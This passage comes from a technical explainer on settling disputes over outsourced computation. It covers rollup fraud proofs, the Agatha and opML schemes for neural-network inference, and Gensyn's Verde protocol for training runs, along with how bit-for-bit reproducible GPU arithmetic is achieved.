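|---|---|---|
| Who may propose or challenge | anyone who posts the bonds | anyone who posts the bonds |
| Bond for proposing a state | 3,600 ETH | 0.08 ETH |
| Bonds during a dispute | 555 and 79 ETH | higher at each level, 691 ETH in total to reach the last |
| Time allowed | 6.4 days | 3.5 days on each side's clock |
| Longest dispute | about 12.7 days | 7 days, plus up to about 10 days of extensions |

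The Arbitrum bond was worth about $9 million at the October 2024 price. Arbitrum sets it this high because a false claim can delay everyone's withdrawals. Anyone can run a "watchtower" node without a bond, but it can only report false claims. To challenge one, the node's owner has to post a rival claim with a bond of the same size, or persuade others to pool money for the bond.

Optimism describes its challenge period as about a week. L2BEAT reports, however, that the system confirms an unchallenged proposal when the three-and-a-half-day clock runs out, so the first challenge has to arrive by then. By the formula above, that clock cannot withstand a full week of censorship. Optimism adds a further delay before users can withdraw, during which a body called the Guardian can reject the result.

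Arbitrum and Optimism both rely on people as well as on the dispute game. On Arbitrum One, nine of the twelve members of an elected Security Council can change the contracts immediately. On OP Mainnet, a similar council and the Optimism Foundation can do so together. These powers help if the referee has a bug, but if the people who hold them are dishonest, one honest challenger is not enough to protect the system.

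Neither project's documentation reports a real dispute that reached a one-step proof on a main network. Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works* replays real moves from Arbitrum Sepolia, a test network. Optimism uses a game on its own test network to illustrate how the bonds rise. Such tests can show that the software works, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker with millions of dollars at stake.

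Some rollups are moving away from the one-week wait. In *Base Azul Adds ZK Proofs to Ethereum Withdrawal Design*, Brooks (2026) reports that Base, a rollup linked to the exchange Coinbase, is adding zero-knowledge proofs and trusted hardware, which should cut withdrawal times to about a day.

### Why graphics processors are harder

*A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* (2025) points out that fraud proofs of this kind need the state after each instruction, not only the final result. Cannon can provide it because it executes one instruction at a time. A graphics processor, the usual hardware for neural networks, runs thousands of threads at once, in an order that can vary between runs. It has no practical way to stop after each instruction and record the state of the whole machine.

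The virtual machines also depend on exact arithmetic. Cannon's registers hold whole numbers, and adding two of them gives the same result on any computer. Neural networks mostly use numbers with fractional parts, and rounding can give two honest parties different sums. In TrueBit's matrix game, an honest challenger's running totals could then differ slightly from the contract's, and a dishonest provider could claim the difference was an error.

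The size of each step is a further obstacle. A MIPS instruction reads or writes at most 8 bytes of memory, so a few kilobytes of proof are enough. For a neural network, the natural step is a whole operator, such as the matrix multiplication described earlier. With 4,096 rows and columns and 2 bytes per number, that multiplication reads and writes about 100 megabytes, far more than a contract on Ethereum can accept or process.

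A provider could avoid all three problems by compiling the network for one of these virtual machines and using only integers. But it would then have to run the network without a graphics processor, which would be far too slow for a large model.

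## Disputing a neural network's output: Agatha and opML

*Agatha* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) estimated that three common image classifiers would take about 620 times as long as normal to run in a rollup's virtual machine. In its system, everyone runs the network at normal speed, and the parties break the computation into small steps only when they disagree. opML, which came two years later, takes the same approach but keeps a virtual machine for the last part of a dispute. Both mainly check inference, which means running a trained model.

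### Agatha: narrowing a dispute to one addition

Agatha breaks each operator in the network's graph into a smaller graph of basic operations on single numbers, such as one addition or one multiplication. An Ethereum contract can carry out any of the 18 kinds of basic operation, using integers to imitate arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts. VGG16, the largest of the three classifiers at 133 megabytes, has 186 operators and about 30 billion basic operations.

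The parties first find the operator on which they differ, then the basic operation inside it. Recording all 30 billion basic operations would take more than 600 gigabytes. With a two-stage search, each party records the 186 operators and then only the basic operations of the disputed one. An operator contains about 160 million basic operations on average, although some operators are thousands of times larger than others.

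The contract also needs to know which operation belongs at each point and where its inputs come from. Before any dispute, the parties therefore agree on a Merkle tree that contains this plan without any values. During a dispute, the provider builds a second tree that includes the values. Zheng and colleagues use the example of a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) multiplied by the column (5, 6):

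| Item | Plan | Correct values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *v*₁ = *in*₁ × *in*₅ | 1 × 5 |
| 2 | *v*₂ = *in*₂ × *in*₆ | 2 × 6 |
| 3 | *v*₃ = *in*₃ × *in*₅ | 3 × 5 |
| 4 | *v*₄ = *in*₄ × *in*₆ | 4 × 6 |
| 5 | *v*₅ = *v*₁ + *v*₂ | 5 + 12 |
| 6 | *v*₆ = *v*₃ + *v*₄ | 15 + 24 |

Suppose the provider has 5 + 13 for item 5. Items 1 to 4 match the challenger's, so the parties disagree only about *v*₂. According to the plan, *v*₂ is the result of item 2, and both parties have already accepted 2 and 6 as its inputs. The contract multiplies 2 by 6, gets 12, and rejects the provider's claim.

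On a simulated copy of Ethereum, posting a result cost about as much as three ordinary payments, and the most expensive dispute cost about as much as 86. Running VGG16 once on Ethereum itself would have cost as much as 4.3 million payments.

Agatha works only if honest parties get exactly the same numbers. Zheng and colleagues ran one matrix multiplication in five programs on the same processor and got five different results. PyTorch, a popular machine learning framework, also gave five different results on five hardware set-ups, three of which differed only in the number of processor cores. Agatha therefore uses integers for matrix multiplication, fixes the order of the remaining calculations and turns off shortcuts that affect rounding.

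These restrictions made the classifiers only 3.0% slower on average. Zheng and colleagues compared Agatha with ordinary software running classifiers that already used integers, so the 3.0% does not account for any accuracy lost in converting them to integers. They ran all their tests on ordinary processors, not graphics processors.

### opML: one program compiled twice

Like Arbitrum, opML compiles one program twice, into a fast version for normal use and a slow one for disputes. The slow version runs on a MIPS virtual machine, and opML borrows some of its code from Optimism's Cannon. Conway and colleagues wrote a small machine learning library for it and a script that converts models from PyTorch and TensorFlow.

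Conway and colleagues consider this general-purpose machine opML's main advantage over Agatha, which handles only the network itself. A chatbot also has to turn text into numbers, run the network again for each new piece of text and store results in between. opML's machine can execute all of these steps, so the contract can settle a dispute about any of them. They could not compare the two systems' speed because Agatha's code is not public.

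The virtual machine has only 4 gigabytes of memory, and the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA takes up about 26, so opML loads data only when the program needs it. At the start, the machine's memory holds a short key for each piece of data instead of the data itself. When an instruction needs a piece, the machine uses the key to fetch it, and later drops it to make room for others. The key for the disputed operator's input is a Merkle root, so neither party can substitute different numbers.

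### From one phase to two

The simplest form of opML bisects the whole run as a sequence of MIPS instructions, so each party has to rerun the entire network in the slow virtual machine. To avoid this, Conway and colleagues split the dispute into two phases. In the first, the parties bisect over the operators in the network's computation graph, and the state at each step is the graph with all the results calculated so far. They can run this phase at full speed on their own hardware. In the second, they run only the disputed operator in the virtual machine and bisect over its instructions.

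The contract must ensure that both phases concern the same calculation. The second phase starts from an empty machine, to which a party adds the program and the Merkle root of the last graph state that both sides accepted. Assembling this starting state on Ethereum would cost too much, so the contract checks a zero-knowledge proof that the party assembled it correctly. At the end, each party must show that the output in the machine's memory matches the result it claimed for that operator. Otherwise, a provider could claim a wrong result in the first phase and then defend a correct calculation in the second.

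Conway and colleagues also analyse how much time this saves. Suppose the network has *n* operators, each taking *m* instructions in the virtual machine, and ordinary hardware is α times as fast as the virtual machine, which they put at tens to hundreds. With one phase, each party executes *nm* instructions in the virtual machine and must record about *nm* states. With two phases, each party must record only about *n* + *m* states, and Conway and colleagues conclude that the computation is α times faster.

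This slightly overstates the gain, because one operator still has to run in the slow machine. If one instruction in the machine takes one unit of time, the two phases together take *nm*/α + *m* units. Leaving out the time spent on hashing, the gain is therefore

*nm* / (*nm*/α + *m*) = α*n* / (*n* + α)

If α is 100, a network with 1,000 operators gains a factor of about 91, while one with eight operators gains about 7. The number of halvings stays the same, since log₂ *n* + log₂ *m* = log₂ *nm*. If a single operator is still too large for the virtual machine, Conway and colleagues suggest adding more phases.

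### One wrong layer, from posted output to verdict

Suppose a network that reads handwritten digits has eight operators, each of which takes 2²⁰ (about a million) instructions in the virtual machine. Given a picture of an 8, the provider posts the answer "3". Its mistake is in operator 6, a matrix multiplication, where it gives one entry as 23 instead of 2×3 + 4×5 + 1×7 = 33.

1. A challenger runs the network on its own hardware, gets "8", puts down a deposit and opens a dispute before the challenge window closes.
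2. The challenger posts the hash of its graph after operator 4, and the provider agrees with it. They disagree about the graph after operator 6 but agree about the one after operator 5. The dispute is therefore about operator 6.
3. Both parties run operator 6 in the virtual machine, starting from the graph they agreed on after operator 5.
4. They bisect this run with 20 more halvings. The challenger's running total for the disputed entry is 6, then 26, then 33. The provider's is 6, then 16, then 23. The search ends at the instruction that adds 20 to 6.
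5. The contract receives this instruction, the two numbers and the hashes that link them to the agreed state. It adds 20 to 6, gets 26, and computes the hash of the resulting state, which matches the challenger's.
6. The provider loses its deposit, the challenger receives a reward, and "8" replaces "3" as the posted answer.

The contract never checks operators 7 and 8, which the provider calculated correctly from wrong inputs. The dispute takes 23 halvings wherever the miscalculated operator is in the network.

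The same procedure works if the provider has secretly run a cheaper model. Most of that model's operators would give different results from those of the promised model, but the agreed starting state fixes the promised model's weights. The search ends at a single instruction that the provider cannot justify with those weights.

### The price of exact arithmetic

The example uses whole numbers. For numbers with fractional parts, opML has two ways of making the fast and slow versions agree exactly.

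One is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores each number as an integer on an agreed scale. On a scale of 1,000, for instance, 0.7284 becomes 728 and loses its last digit. Integer sums are the same in any order, so many processor cores can share the work. Conway and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minimal but do not measure it.

The other is a software library that does fractional arithmetic using only integer instructions, so every computer rounds the same way. This keeps more precision, but each addition takes many instructions instead of one. Both versions must also add the numbers in the same order, which makes it harder to divide the work among processors. Conway and colleagues do not report how much slower this method is.

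### Measured results and announcements

The opML paper has no measurements section. The available timings come from the developers' posts on Ethereum's research forum, mainly *opML is All You Need* by Conway and Yao.

| Model | Hardware | What the developers report |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten-digit classifier | PC | one run in the virtual machine within 1 second, a whole dispute within 1 minute |
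| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | PC without a graphics processor | a whole dispute within 20 minutes |
| LLaMA 2, size not given | ordinary processor | 10 seconds to load, 2 minutes to write a paragraph |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | not given | an invitation to try it online, with no timings |

The first two rows show that the dispute game works from start to finish, including for a language model of moderate size. The digit classifier used one phase and the 7-billion-parameter language model used two. But the developers ran both disputes on a local test copy of Ethereum, where messages do not compete with other traffic. They do not report the language model's output length or the time spent on each of its phases. The post's title announces a 13-billion-parameter run, but the developers give no timings for it.

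Some of the features in the paper were also unfinished. On its project page, Hyper Oracle, the company behind opML, lists inference as complete, graphics processor support as in progress, and training as pending, although the paper describes how opML would handle training.

Conway and Yao expect a challenge window of less than ten minutes because they think a model's output needs less security than a rollup that holds people's money. That may be long enough to rerun a small model, but it leaves almost no time to overcome censorship of a challenge. Arbitrum uses a much longer window for this reason.

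A reader of the post raised another problem, that a dishonest provider could post only the Merkle root of the input, keep the input secret so that nobody else could repeat the calculation, and wait for the window to close. Conway and Yao replied that opML assumes challengers can get both the model and the input, and that they were still looking for ways to guarantee this. They also acknowledged that users lose privacy, because every challenger needs to see the data.

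### The on-chain AI oracle

Hyper Oracle, later renamed ORA, used opML to build an oracle, a service that supplies outside information to contracts on a blockchain. According to the launch post, *OAO*, a user's contract sends a prompt and the number of the model it wants. A computer running opML produces the answer and posts it, which starts the challenge window. The oracle passes the answer to the user's contract immediately and sends a new one if a challenge succeeds. A contract that pays out on the first answer without waiting for the window to close therefore gets no protection from the dispute game.

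The oracle started with LLaMA 2 and Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Blockworks' *ORA’s on-chain AI oracle is now available on Ethereum mainnet* also lists Grok, a model with 314 billion parameters, and quotes ORA's founder, Kartin Wong, as saying that only opML could put it on a blockchain. Neither the article nor the launch post gives the time a dispute over a model of that size would take.

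By 2026 there was little sign of activity. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the last change to the opML code to 11 December 2024. In February 2026, SourcePulse's *opml by ora-io* also put the last change about a year earlier and listed no new bug reports or proposed changes in the previous 30 days. In June 2026, the documentation of Linea, another Ethereum rollup, still listed the oracle, with Stable Diffusion and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but this doesn't show that anyone was using the service.

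ORA also issued a token, which had lost 99.99% of its peak value by late November 2026, according to CoinMarketCap's *ORA*. Only $4.55 worth traded in a day. These figures reflect investors' interest more than use of the oracle. The only available usage figure is ORA's own claim of 180,000 requests, which Own Your Mind's *ORA*, a critical review of the project, repeats without verification. The review found no published security audit.

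There appears to be no public record of a real dispute over the oracle's answers. Hyper Oracle warns on the project page that the opML code is unaudited and should not be used to secure money.

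## Disputing a training run: the Verde protocol

Agatha and opML settle disputes about networks whose weights stay fixed. Everyone knows the promised weights before the dispute begins, so the referee can check disputed numbers against them. Training changes the weights at every step, and nobody knows in advance what they should be after, say, step 5,000, so the referee has to start from the last weights that both sides accept.

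A training run is also far larger. The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters, stored as 4-byte numbers, take up 32 gigabytes. Adam's two running averages take up another 64, so the state after each step is 96 gigabytes. A run has thousands of steps. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of 80,957 steps for a model of only 1.6 billion parameters. In each step, a provider can cheat in the backward pass or the optimizer update as well as in the forward pass.

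Arun and colleagues designed Verde to search a disputed training run in two phases, first for the disputed step and then for the disputed operator within it. Verde requires honest providers to produce bitwise identical results, which the team tries to ensure with RepOps, its library of reproducible operators.

### Finding the disputed training step

The referee could compare two lists of hashes if both providers hashed their state after every step, but hashing a large state is slow. On a computer with an Apple M3 chip, Arun and colleagues needed about 2.5 seconds to hash the weights and Adam averages of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and about 15 seconds for 8 billion. At 15 seconds a step, a run of 8,000 steps would take 33 hours longer.

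In Verde, each provider saves and hashes a few evenly spaced checkpoints during training, and adds more closely spaced ones if there is a dispute. Suppose providers A and B each train a model for 8,000 steps, using 20 checkpoints per level, and their results first differ at step 5,309.

| Level | Stretch compared | Steps between checkpoints | Last match | First difference | Steps each provider re-runs first |
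|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 8,000 | 400 | 5,200 | 5,600 | none |
| 2 | 5,200 to 5,600 | 20 | 5,300 | 5,320 | 400 |
| 3 | 5,300 to 5,320 | 1 | 5,308 | 5,309 | 20 |

At each level, the providers send all their hashes at once, so the search takes three rounds instead of the 13 that halving would need. Each provider sends 60 hashes in total, which is less than 2 kilobytes.

### Less re-running or less storage

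With *N* checkpoints per level, each provider re-runs at most this fraction of the training:

1/*N* + 1/*N*² + 1/*N*³ + … = 1/(*N* − 1)

More checkpoints mean less re-running but more storage. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures are:

| | *N* = 20 | *N* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Training to re-run | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Storage for the weights alone | 640 gigabytes | 3.2 terabytes |
| Storage for the weights and Adam's averages | 1.9 terabytes | 9.6 terabytes |
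| Time to hash the first-level checkpoints | 5 minutes | 25 minutes |

Arun and colleagues count only the weights when they estimate that 20 checkpoints take a few hundred gigabytes of storage and 100 take a few terabytes. A provider also needs Adam's running averages to resume training, so the third row is more realistic.

Re-running also affects the deadlines. If the original training took four weeks, a provider needs about 34 hours with 20 checkpoints, or about seven hours with 100, to re-run the first disputed stretch before it can send the next set of hashes. A referee that allowed only an hour per reply, which is enough for many blockchain disputes, would disqualify honest providers for missing the deadline.

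### From the training step to one operator

Once the referee has narrowed the dispute to step 5,309, each provider re-runs that step and records what every operator did. The record follows the step's operator graph, with extra nodes that load the weights, the optimizer state and the training examples. The graph also shows which results of the forward pass the backward pass reuses.

For each node, the provider records:

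- the nodes that its inputs come from;
- the nodes that its outputs go to;
- the operator and its settings;
- a hash of each input tensor;
- a hash of each output tensor.

Each provider then hashes every node's record and sends the referee the list of hashes in an order fixed beforehand. For a step with 5,000 nodes, the list is 160 kilobytes. The referee finds the first node whose hashes differ and asks both providers for the full record of that node.

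The referee must also check that this list belongs to the same training step as the checkpoint hash from the first phase. Suppose the checkpoint hash covered only the new weights, and B had claimed false weights after step 5,309. B could then copy A's correct list in the second phase, and the referee would find no node on which A and B differed.

Verde prevents this by using a Merkle root as the checkpoint hash. The tree's leaves are the hashes of all the node records for the step that led to the checkpoint. When a provider sends its list in the second phase, the referee computes the root and compares it with the hash the provider gave in the first phase. B's copied list would fail this check. The root also commits the provider to the new state, because the update nodes' records contain hashes of the new weights and averages.

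Checkpoints in this format take longer to hash because a provider has to hash every tensor that goes into or comes out of a node, including gradients and intermediate results that it would normally discard. The timings above cover only the weights and Adam's averages, so they are too low for the full format. Arun and colleagues give no timings for that format.

### How the referee decides

A model with a single weight is enough to show the possible disputes. Suppose the weight is 2, the training example has input 3 and target 10, the loss is the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.01.

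| Node | Calculation | Correct values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | prediction *p* = *w* × *x* | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| 2 | slope of the loss *e* = 2(*p* − *y*) | 2 × (6 − 10) = −8 |
| 3 | gradient *g* = *e* × *x* | −8 × 3 = −24 |
| 4 | new weight *w*′ = *w* − 0.01*g* | 2 + 0.24 = 2.24 |

A is honest. B can cheat in four ways, and the referee has a different check for each.

- B uses a learning rate of 0.001 in node 4. The providers' records now differ in the operator's settings, so the referee looks up the client's specification, which gives 0.01. The same check catches a missing operator or a wrong connection between nodes.
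- B starts from a weight of 1. The records differ in the hash of an input to node 1 that comes from the starting checkpoint. The referee asks both providers for a Merkle proof that their value belongs to the checkpoint they agreed on, and B cannot produce one.
- B uses −6 as the slope in node 3, although node 2 gave −8. The records differ in the hash of an input that comes from an earlier node. Node 3 is the first node on which the providers differ, so they must have the same record for node 2. The referee asks for that record and finds the hash of −8 among its outputs.
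- B uses the correct inputs in node 3 but reports a gradient of −20. Only the output hashes differ. The referee obtains the inputs −8 and 3, checks them against the agreed hashes, multiplies them and gets −24.

The referee has to do training arithmetic only in the last dispute. In the others, it compares records and hashes. B's wrong slope in node 3 would also give a wrong gradient, −18, but the referee doesn't need to calculate it because the false input already decides the dispute.

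### How much work the referee saves

Without the second phase, the referee would need to receive a whole checkpoint and run a full training step. Arun and colleagues estimate that checking one operator takes about a hundredth of the computation and communication. The large multiplications in a language model's attention layers can be split into smaller ones that each need only dozens of megabytes of memory. They implemented the protocol and measured how much RepOps slows down the providers, but they report no timing for a complete dispute or for the referee's part in it.

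The saving depends heavily on splitting up operators. In Open-1B, the model that Donaghy and colleagues trained, the last layer has a matrix of 2,048 × 128,256 weights, which takes up about 525 megabytes at 2 bytes per weight. The Adam update for this matrix reads the weights, their gradients and both running averages, which total about 3.2 gigabytes. The model's whole training state is about 16 gigabytes, so a referee that had to check this update as one operator would still receive about a fifth of that amount.

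An Adam update is easy to split because each weight can be updated separately once its gradient is known. A matrix multiplication could be split with TrueBit's game, in which a party posts the running totals for a single disputed entry. RepOps adds the terms of each entry in a fixed order, so honest parties would get the same running totals. Arun and colleagues say that such extra phases are possible but don't work out a protocol for them.

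### More than two providers

Arun and colleagues describe Verde for two providers. In a footnote, they suggest handling larger groups by repeating the two-party dispute or holding a tournament. If ten providers all report different results, the honest one could have to re-run up to 47% of the training over nine disputes with 20 checkpoints per level, or about 9% with 100.

They also propose to treat providers that report the same final result as one party. This is unsafe as it stands because a dishonest provider could report the honest provider's result and then lose the dispute on purpose, which is also the problem that ruled out simple knockout tournaments. Verde's final hash doesn't prevent this because it covers only the last training step.

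Gensyn, the company where most of Verde's designers work, later described a version that would help. In Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production*, each provider commits to every training step and combines these commitments in a second Merkle tree. The referee could then merge only providers whose second trees have the same root, as in Nehab and Teixeira's tournaments. But providers would have to hash every step, which the original design avoids.

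The original Verde also has no referee that can run on a blockchain. Ethereum's contracts have no built-in arithmetic for numbers with fractional parts, and Arun and colleagues leave this problem to future work. For now, the referee has to be an ordinary computer, which could belong to the client.

### Judge, and what Gensyn built afterwards

Gensyn first presented Verde as part of a market in which anyone could sell computing power for machine learning. It released its first product built on Verde, Judge, on 27 August 2025. Judge has the narrower purpose of using AI models to grade the output of other models. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* argues that graders available only through a company's online service are unreliable, because the company can change the model without notice and nobody else can repeat the result. In Judge, several providers run the same grading job, and if their results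 differ, Verde is supposed to identify the provider responsible.

The launch post also describes an addition to Verde. Compilers rearrange a network's graph before it runs, so the operations a provider runs may not match the nodes the parties agreed on. For example, one node that multiplies by a weight matrix and adds a constant may become three operations. Gensyn's compiler labels each operation with the original node's number and merges operations again only if their labels match. The parties can then trace any disputed operation back to the agreed graph.

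Gensyn demonstrated Judge with a game in which models bet on the answer to a reasoning problem as evidence appeared piece by piece. Correct bets paid more the earlier they were made, and Judge decided the outcome.

Gensyn says Verde and RepOps are "already deployed in Judge", but it doesn't say how many jobs Judge has handled, whether any led to a dispute, how long a dispute takes, or who acts as provider and referee. Judge runs only finished models, so any disputes it has settled would not have tested Verde's search through training steps or its handling of backward passes and updates.

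Gensyn's newer products check a result by repeating the whole job. *Introducing REE*, from March 2026, presents a tool that runs a model reproducibly and issues a receipt with hashes of the model, the prompt and the output. Anyone who doubts the output can run the model again and compare. *How AI Settlement Works* describes the same method for Delphi, Gensyn's prediction market, with no referee and no search for the disputed operator. Repeating the job makes sense for a single answer from a model that the doubter can run, since a dispute game would save little, but it would take far too much computation for a long training run.

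By November 2026, Gensyn's documentation listed RL Swarm, whose models took part in the betting game, among products the company no longer maintains. According to the same documentation, receipts from earlier versions of the tool may fail the check in the current version, because software changes can alter the output. Parties to a dispute would therefore have to agree on the exact software version as well as the model and data.

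Gensyn has also proposed a way to check training with less computation. One provider does the whole run and saves checkpoints, and a second repeats only one randomly chosen stretch between checkpoints. If there are 20 stretches and the first provider cheats in one, the check has a 5% chance of choosing that stretch. Gensyn wants to deter cheating with a penalty far larger than the payment for the job. But this method lacks Verde's guarantee that one honest provider is enough to get the right result, and a provider paid by someone else to plant a backdoor might risk the penalty.

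### From one graphics processor to 48

The version of RepOps in the Verde paper works only if each provider uses a single graphics processor, which rules out most large training runs. Training even the 8-billion-parameter Llama model needed more memory than Arun and colleagues had, so the storage figures above describe a job they could not run on their hardware. They did fine-tune the model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

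Most of the team's later work concerns reproducibility. *Verification of Machine Learning Programs via Bitwise-Reproducible Operators*, by Verde's nine designers and Jacob Lin, won the Best Poster Award at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. In September 2026, Donaghy and colleagues, also at Gensyn, released Open-1B, which they trained on 48 graphics processors. They fixed the order in which the processors combined their gradients, so that anyone can repeat a training step on a single device and get the same bits.

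In the Open-1B run, hashing took about 6 seconds per step, which was 5% of the time on eight processors and 21% on 48, where the training itself was faster. Over the whole run, hashing took about 5.6 of the 27.8 days. Donaghy and colleagues attribute much of this time to copying the state out of the graphics processors before hashing it, and expect to remove nearly all of it by hashing on the processors themselves.

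With a hash for every step, Verde's first phase would need hardly any re-running. Two providers with runs of this length could each send the referee their full list of hashes, about 2.6 megabytes, and the referee would find the first difference immediately. Donaghy and colleagues also published a checkpoint every 100 steps. A provider that kept these could recover the disputed state by re-running at most 100 steps, or 0.12% of the training. The roughly 800 checkpoints would need about 13 terabytes of storage.

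Open-1B has no dispute game. Volunteers check its one published run by repeating individual steps, whereas in Verde the second provider repeats every step. At the speed that Donaghy and colleagues measured on eight H100 processors, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and about 2.4 years for the whole run. The volunteers therefore have to divide up the steps, and a false step goes unnoticed unless someone honest repeats it.

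If a volunteer reports a mismatch, other people have to repeat the step to find out who is right. Verde's second phase could settle the dispute by checking one operator, but both sides would have to hash the step's graph nodes, because the published hashes cover only the data, weights, optimizer memory and gradients.

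## Making honest runs agree bit for bit

Verde can only find a cheat if honest providers get identical results, and on ordinary graphics processors (GPUs) they often don't. The main cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with fractional parts in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so nearly every addition rounds its result. Xie, Zhang and Chen (2025), in *RepDL*, give an example with three numbers in the common 32-bit format, FP32:

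(0.5 + 10⁹) − 10⁹ = 0

0.5 + (10⁹ − 10⁹) = 0.5

Near a billion, neighbouring FP32 numbers are 64 apart, so adding 0.5 to a billion gives a billion again. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.5 remains. Longer sums have more possible results. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a short program adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals.

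### Why the order changes

A GPU adds a long list of numbers by dividing it among many cores and then combining their subtotals. If four cores share 1,000 numbers, each adds 250. If eight cores share them, each adds 125, and the subtotals round differently. Several things can change how the work is divided or combined:

- Some programs let each core add its subtotal to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order can vary from run to run. Running a language model rarely involves this, but the backward pass in training often does.
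- Software libraries have several programs, called kernels, for the same operator. They select one according to the size of the tensors or the result of a speed test.
- A server usually processes several users' requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch affects both the choice of kernel and the division of the work.
- GPU generations differ in their number of cores and amount of fast memory, so libraries divide the same sum differently on each.
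- Training on several GPUs adds another sum, over the gradients from each device.

Besides the order of operations, differences in hardware and mathematical libraries can change results. Hardware can compute *a* × *b* + *c* with one rounding or two, and libraries differ in the last digits they return for functions such as the logarithm. Donaghy and colleagues found that Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default.

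These differences usually start in the last digit but can grow. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences early in a reasoning model's answer can lead to a different chain of reasoning. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that differences in batch size, GPU count and GPU generation can change the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model by up to nine percentage points.

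### What this does to a dispute

Suppose provider A trains a model honestly on A100 GPUs, while provider B uses H100s and plants a backdoor at step 5,309. In the first matrix multiplication of step 1, A gets 0.73105860 for some entry and B gets 0.73105854. Neither has cheated yet, but the hashes of their results are completely different, because a hash does not show how close two numbers are. The weights then differ after step 1 and at every later checkpoint.

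The search therefore ends at that first multiplication, and the referee never examines step 5,309. As in the earlier example of two machines doubling 3, the verdict depends on whose rounding the referee's hardware happens to match. A careful challenger would also hesitate to object to a wrong result, since it could not tell a rounding difference from fraud.

### A fixed order of operations: RepDL and RepOps

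One remedy is to make every device add numbers in the same order. RepDL, a library built by Xie and colleagues at Microsoft Research, does this. It also rounds the results of basic functions, such as the exponential, to the floating-point number nearest the exact answer, so every device gets the same value.

Fixing the order does not mean giving up parallel computing. Each entry of a matrix product is a separate sum, so different cores can calculate different entries at the same time. Only the additions within an entry need a fixed order. Arun and colleagues use this loop in RepOps, where *A* has *M* rows, *B* has *N* columns, and each entry of the product *C* is a sum of *K* terms:

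```
for each row i from 1 to M:            (any order)
    for each column j from 1 to N:     (any order)
        total = 0
        for k = 1, 2, ..., K:          (always this order)
            total = total + A[i,k] * B[k,j]
        C[i,j] = total
```

This works well when there are many more entries than cores. Xie and colleagues give the example of ResNet-50, an image classifier with layers that compute 802,816 separate sums for a single image, enough to keep all 6,912 cores of an A100 busy. They describe RepDL's slowdown as mild but give no measurements.

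Arun and colleagues did measure RepOps, against PyTorch with Nvidia's own optimised kernels. Large matrix multiplications took about 35% longer on a T4 GPU and 60–70% longer on an RTX 3090. With matrices of only 256 rows and columns, where more cores sit idle, the extra time was around 200%. For whole models it was:

| Model | GPU | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | T4 | 74% | 258% |
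| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (LoRA fine-tuning) |

These figures understate the overhead for modern training, because both sides of the comparison used FP32. Developers now usually train in 16-bit or smaller formats, which run much faster on tensor cores, the parts of a GPU that multiply small matrices in one instruction. According to Xie and colleagues, low-precision arithmetic in these cores follows no common standard and varies between chips. A library that fixes the order of additions in software cannot control the additions inside a tensor core.

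For Open-1B, Donaghy and colleagues extended RepOps to bf16, a 16-bit format, and to 8-bit integers. On eight H100s, the bf16 version took 12.2 times as long as PyTorch. The integer version, which they used for the released model, took 6.8 times as long on eight GPUs and 5.2 times as long on 48. It can use tensor cores because integer sums are exact in any order. But the integer arithmetic changed the model somewhat. By the end of training, its loss differed by about 0.2 from that of a bf16 PyTorch version.

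Open-1B's version of RepOps also sets rules for the other sources of disagreement. All devices replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, because Apple's GPUs already do. RepOps computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position, so the number of cores doesn't affect the result. It always rounds twice in *a* × *b* + *c*, whereas RepDL allows the instruction that rounds once. Either rounding rule works if all parties to a dispute use the same one.

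To repeat a step of the 48-GPU run on one device, the auditor needs the same data in the same order and must add the gradients in the same groups. Donaghy and colleagues define one fixed stream of training text that does not depend on the number of GPUs. The auditor's program works through the 48 GPUs' shares one after another. It adds up the gradients for each GPU, then for the eight GPUs in each machine, and then combines the six machines' totals in a fixed pattern of pairs. In a separate timing test, combining gradients across machines in this pattern took 13% longer than Nvidia's standard method with two machines and 3.5 times as long with six.

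### Higher precision with a log of rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues let each GPU add numbers in any order. The provider trains in 64-bit arithmetic (FP64) and rounds to FP32 after each layer's calculation, in both the forward and the backward pass. The FP64 results from two GPUs differ mostly in digits that the rounding removes.

Rounding fails when the provider's and auditor's results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, if the provider gets 2.4999 and the auditor gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The provider therefore logs that it rounded down, so the auditor also rounds down and gets 2.

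However, the auditor must not copy every rounding direction. If the provider gets 2.0001 and the auditor gets 1.9999, both round to 2, but the provider rounds down to get there. If the auditor also rounded down, it would get 1. The provider therefore logs "ignore" for any value close to its rounded result, and logs a direction only for values closer to a rounding boundary.

An audit then goes as follows.

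1. The provider trains the model, writes the log, and builds a Merkle tree over hashes of its checkpoints.
2. If the client calls in an auditor, the provider hands over the log, the random numbers and the training settings.
3. The auditor repeats the training on its own GPUs, corrects its rounding from the log, and builds its own tree.
4. If the roots match, the provider passes. Otherwise the two descend their trees to the first checkpoint on which they differ, and a judge can examine that part of the run.

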